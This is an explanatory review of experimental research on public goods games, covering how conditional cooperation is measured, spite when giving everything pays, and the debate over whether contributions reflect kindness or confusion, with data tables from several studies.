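In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a way to measure how a person's giving depends on what others give. Each of four players chooses an ordinary contribution between 0 and 20 tokens. Each also fills in a table stating what they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 20. A random draw then picks one player whose table counts, and the other three give their ordinary contributions. Since any line of the table may affect how much real money players earn, they have a reason to fill it in carefully.

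Players fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. A selfish player enters zero on every line, while a conditional cooperator enters higher numbers as the others' average rises. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, repeated this exercise and sorted the tables from three earlier studies by the same rules.

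| Study | People | Zero on every line | Conditional cooperators | Closest to matching one for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001 | 44 | 29.5% | 50.0% | 27.3% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010 | 140 | 22.9% | 52.1% | 32.9% |
| Fischbacher and colleagues, 2012 | 136 | 14.7% | 70.6% | 38.2% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues, 2022 | 148 | 22.3% | 52.7% | 27.0% |

The last column uses a different sorting, which assigns each contribution table to the nearest of five simple patterns. Such labels simplify very varied behaviour. In a pooled sample from six studies, 551 people gave 397 different tables, 381 of which came from only one person each. The only exact patterns that were at all common were contributing zero throughout and perfectly matching others' contributions. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, Chaudhuri's survey of the work since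 Ledyard's, also counts many participants as conditional cooperators.

Conditional cooperation could explain why giving declines. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding*, attribute the decline to people who, on average, only partly match what others give. If the five types occurred in the same shares as in their sample and followed their simple patterns exactly, the average response to an average contribution of G would be about 0.43G + 0.7 tokens. If people started at 10 tokens and always expected the others to repeat the last round, contributions would fall to 5.0, 2.9, and 1.9, and settle at about 1.2.

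Real contributions fall much more slowly, by about half a token per round, so if this account is right, people must be slow to revise what they expect others to contribute. *The stability of conditional cooperation* argues that falling expectations cannot explain the whole decline.

### When the equilibrium lies inside the range

In the linear game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so any mistake means giving too much and looks like generosity. If the equilibrium lies between zero and the maximum contribution, people can mistakenly give too much or too little.

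In a symmetric contribution game that Claudia Keser ran in 1996, the dominant strategy was to give 7 of 20 tokens, and the group did best if everybody gave all 20. Participants gave more than 7 on average. Bracht and colleagues studied pairs without an incentive scheme, whose contributions also started well above equilibrium and then fell back towards it.

These equilibria lie in the lower part of the range. Isaac and Walker varied the equilibrium in a 1998 experiment, and Susan Laury and Charles Holt later reviewed the evidence from similar games. People tend to give more than the equilibrium when it is low, but the excess shrinks as the equilibrium rises and can become a shortfall near the top. Altruism raises contributions wherever the equilibrium is, so it cannot explain a shortfall. Random errors pull the average towards the middle of the range, so they raise contributions when the equilibrium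 is 7 out of 20 and lower them when it is 16. At least part of the excess at low equilibria is therefore probably due to error.

Fallucchi and colleagues used interior equilibria to check whether conditional cooperators understand what they are doing. In one of their games, the pool still paid 0.4 per token to each of four players, but a player who kept z tokens received 1.18z − 0.03z² instead of z. A 14th kept token adds less than the 0.4 it would return from the pool, so a selfish player keeps 13 and gives 7. If all give 7, each earns about 21.5, compared with 32 if all give 20.

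If the other three give nothing, a player who matches them earns 11.6, while one who gives 7 earns about 13.1 and raises each of the others' earnings by 2.8. Matching contributions below 7 therefore leaves everyone worse off than giving 7. A player who copies the others from habit, or who has not understood the game, would match them anyway.

In one of the new games, the strong matchers' typical table gave 7 when the others gave less than 7, and matched the others from there up. In another, the selfish best response fell from 9 to 4 as the others gave more, and the matchers' typical table first fell with it and then rose to follow the others. Filling in a table like that takes a fair grasp of the payoffs. The people who gave almost nothing in the linear game also seemed to understand the payoffs, since their typical tables in the new games were almost exactly the selfish best responses.

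Another 22% had given roughly half of what the others gave in the linear game. In two of the three new games, their tables did not differ significantly from those of the selfish players. Some of their giving in the linear game may therefore have come from misunderstanding.

### When giving everything pays best

If m is above 1, a selfish player, an altruist and a Kantian should all give everything. Confused players might still hold something back, and spiteful players might too, accepting a loss to make others lose more.

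Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, ran this game at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Groups of seven played ten rounds with a return of m = 0.7 and ten with m = 1/0.7 (about 1.43), and each player had 10 units per round. Contributions fell short of the full 10 units at the high return by at least as much as they exceeded zero at the low return.

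Saijo and Nakamura attributed this to spite. At the high return, a player who keeps one unit loses 0.43, and each of the other six loses 1.43. The keeper gains one unit relative to everyone else, so a player who cares only about finishing first keeps everything at both returns. Few people can have cared only about that, because each withheld unit lowers the group's total earnings by 9.

In *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007) repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai. The table gives lower bounds on the average contribution at the low return and upper bounds at the high return, and the average differed significantly from each bound.

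| Sessions | m = 0.7 (selfish choice 0): average above | m = 1.43 (selfish choice 10): average below |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, low return first | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| Japan, high return first | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| China, low return first | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| China, high return first | 3.3 | 7.7 |

The Chinese students gave more at both returns. In both countries, people gave significantly more at the high return if they had already played ten rounds at the low one. This suggests that some of the shortfall came from inexperience, because a taste for spite should not depend much on which game comes first.

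Brandts, Saijo and Schram (2000), in *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors*, found no spite in Japan, and an earlier replication had found none among Canadian students. They ran 20 sessions in Osaka, Amsterdam, Barcelona and Arizona. In every round, each member of a group of four divided nine tokens ten times, at ten different returns, some above 1 and some below. One of the ten decisions, drawn at random, determined the pay. At the highest return in the main Japanese sessions, each member earned 288 yen if all four contributed everything. If one member kept everything while the others contributed everything, that member earned only 234 yen, but the other three earned 216. Differences between the countries were small, and Brandts and colleagues concluded that confusion alone could not account for the contributions.

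Rolf Kümmerli and his colleagues argued in 2010 that people avoid the extremes of giving nothing and giving everything. Their participants, too, did not give everything even when doing so would have earned them the most. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* reproduces the abstract of their paper.

Burton-Chellew and West collected ten games with m above 1, with 255 participants in all. In the first round, people gave an average of 66% of their tokens. We can use this to roughly estimate the effect of error in the ordinary game. Suppose some players choose at random, and so give half their tokens on average, while the rest make the selfish choice, which is to give everything when m is above 1 and nothing in the ordinary game. An average of 66% then means that about 68% of players choose at random. The same share of random players would give an average of 34%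 in the ordinary game, where people begin at 49%. By this estimate, error accounts for about two thirds of first-round contributions, leaving about 15 percentage points for kindness or anything else that favours giving.

The estimate is crude. It overstates error and understates kindness if some people held back out of spite when m was above 1. The two sets of games also differ in group size and in how much a mistake costs. Still, the 66% would be hard to explain if everyone understood the game and wished the others well.

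### Kindness or confusion

Andreoni tried to measure kindness and confusion separately in 1995. Some of his groups earned money in the usual way. In others, each person's pay depended only on how their tokens ranked against those of the other players. The total payout was then fixed, so contributing couldn't benefit the group, and any contributions were probably mistakes. He estimated that about three quarters of participants cooperated, half of them out of confusion and half out of kindness. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban used computers as the other players, so that contributions couldn't benefit anyone else, and also attributed about half of cooperation to confusion.

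Burton-Chellew and West give confusion a larger role. They think most people start out unsure how to earn the most and learn from their own earnings to give less. Learning should be faster when earnings depend more on a player's own choice. In the four-player linear game with m = 0.4, a player's own choice can change their earnings by 0.6 × 20 = 12 tokens, and the others' choices can change them by 0.4 × 60 = 24. The player therefore controls a third of the possible range. In general the share is

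(1 − m) / ((1 − m) + (n − 1)m)

A player's own contribution accounts for a smaller share of the variation in their payoff when the group is larger or the return is higher. Across the 237 games that Burton-Chellew and West analysed, contributions fell faster where this share was larger, as expected if players learn from their payoffs. None of the altruistic models they tried fitted the decline as well.

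In a separate experiment, 216 people put coins into what they knew only as a "black box" that returned coins according to a formula plus chance. The chance part was really other players' contributions. In groups of three with m = 0.4, where a player's own choice determined 43% of the range of possible payoffs, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Where that share was only 11% (m = 0.8) or 12% (groups of twelve), contributions ended just above 50%. Nobody in this experiment could have been giving out of kindness, and the decline resembles that of ordinary games. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* found that people can learn even when the share is this small.

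The link between control and the decline in contributions is weaker evidence against altruism than it may seem. The ratio of the two ranges, 12/24 in the example, is also the minimum weight that an altruist must put on the others' payoffs to contribute. Altruists should therefore give more in the same games in which selfish players learn slowly. But altruism explains the higher giving in those games better than it explains the slower decline.

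Two other findings support learning more clearly. Control over one's own earnings mattered less when players could see what their groupmates earned, because they could then learn by comparing. People who care about fairness and already understand the game can work out others' earnings from their contributions, so seeing those earnings should not change what they do. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that a higher m did not make people give more when they chose only once. If people gave because of what their gift does for others, they should give more when each gift does more, even in a single round.

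*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* separately varied whether players saw their own earnings and whether they saw the others' contributions. Contributions declined more when players saw their earnings than when they saw what others contributed. More than half of the participants also said they mainly wanted to make as much money as possible.

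The same doubt applies to the conditional tables. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) warns that a confused player can fill in the table the same way a conditional cooperator would. In a 2016 experiment by Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West, people filled it in this way even when they knew that the other players were computers.

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) responded that earlier participants had received too little instruction. They required their own participants to answer control questions correctly before continuing. By their measure, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other misunderstood the game after this. The researchers suggested that contributions to computers follow social norms.

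The share of participants who answer wrongly depends heavily on the question. Wang and colleagues asked how much a person should contribute to earn the most if the others had given 30, and the correct answer is zero. The 2016 experiment had asked whether the contribution that earns the most depends on what the others give, and the correct answer is no. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in Wang and colleagues' second study got the 2016 question wrong. Some may have believed that their choice could influence the others' choices within the same round. In a much larger study of 2,042 people, about 40% wrongly answered a question like Wang and colleagues', which also came after control questions.

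Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, lighter instructions. They also note that people misunderstand what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves, so confusion can raise or lower contributions. In *Reply to Strømland et al* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should reduce confusion, not use it to explain cooperation.

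*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment that told participants which choices earn the most for the individual and for the group. This should have reduced contributions if most came from ignorance of the best strategies, but neither the conditional tables nor the contributions in a repeated game changed significantly. Together with the tables of Fallucchi's strong matchers, this is the best evidence that a sizeable minority of people know that giving costs them money and give anyway, provided that others do too. This evidence fits Andreoni's estimate better than either extreme.

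The two sides also disagree about why contributions rise when a game restarts. In 1988 Andreoni told players who had finished ten rounds that they would play some more, and contributions jumped back up. If the decline came only from learning that giving doesn't pay, there should be no jump. Such evidence led Kurzban et al. (2001) to conclude that learning alone does not explain the decline. A University of Trento talk announcement, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, attributes the jump to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Burton-Chellew reported in 2022 that the jump occurs even when people know that their groupmates are computers, which points to confusion. It disappears when players cannot see one another's contributions, which points to self-interest, since people who give to encourage others have no reason to give unseen.
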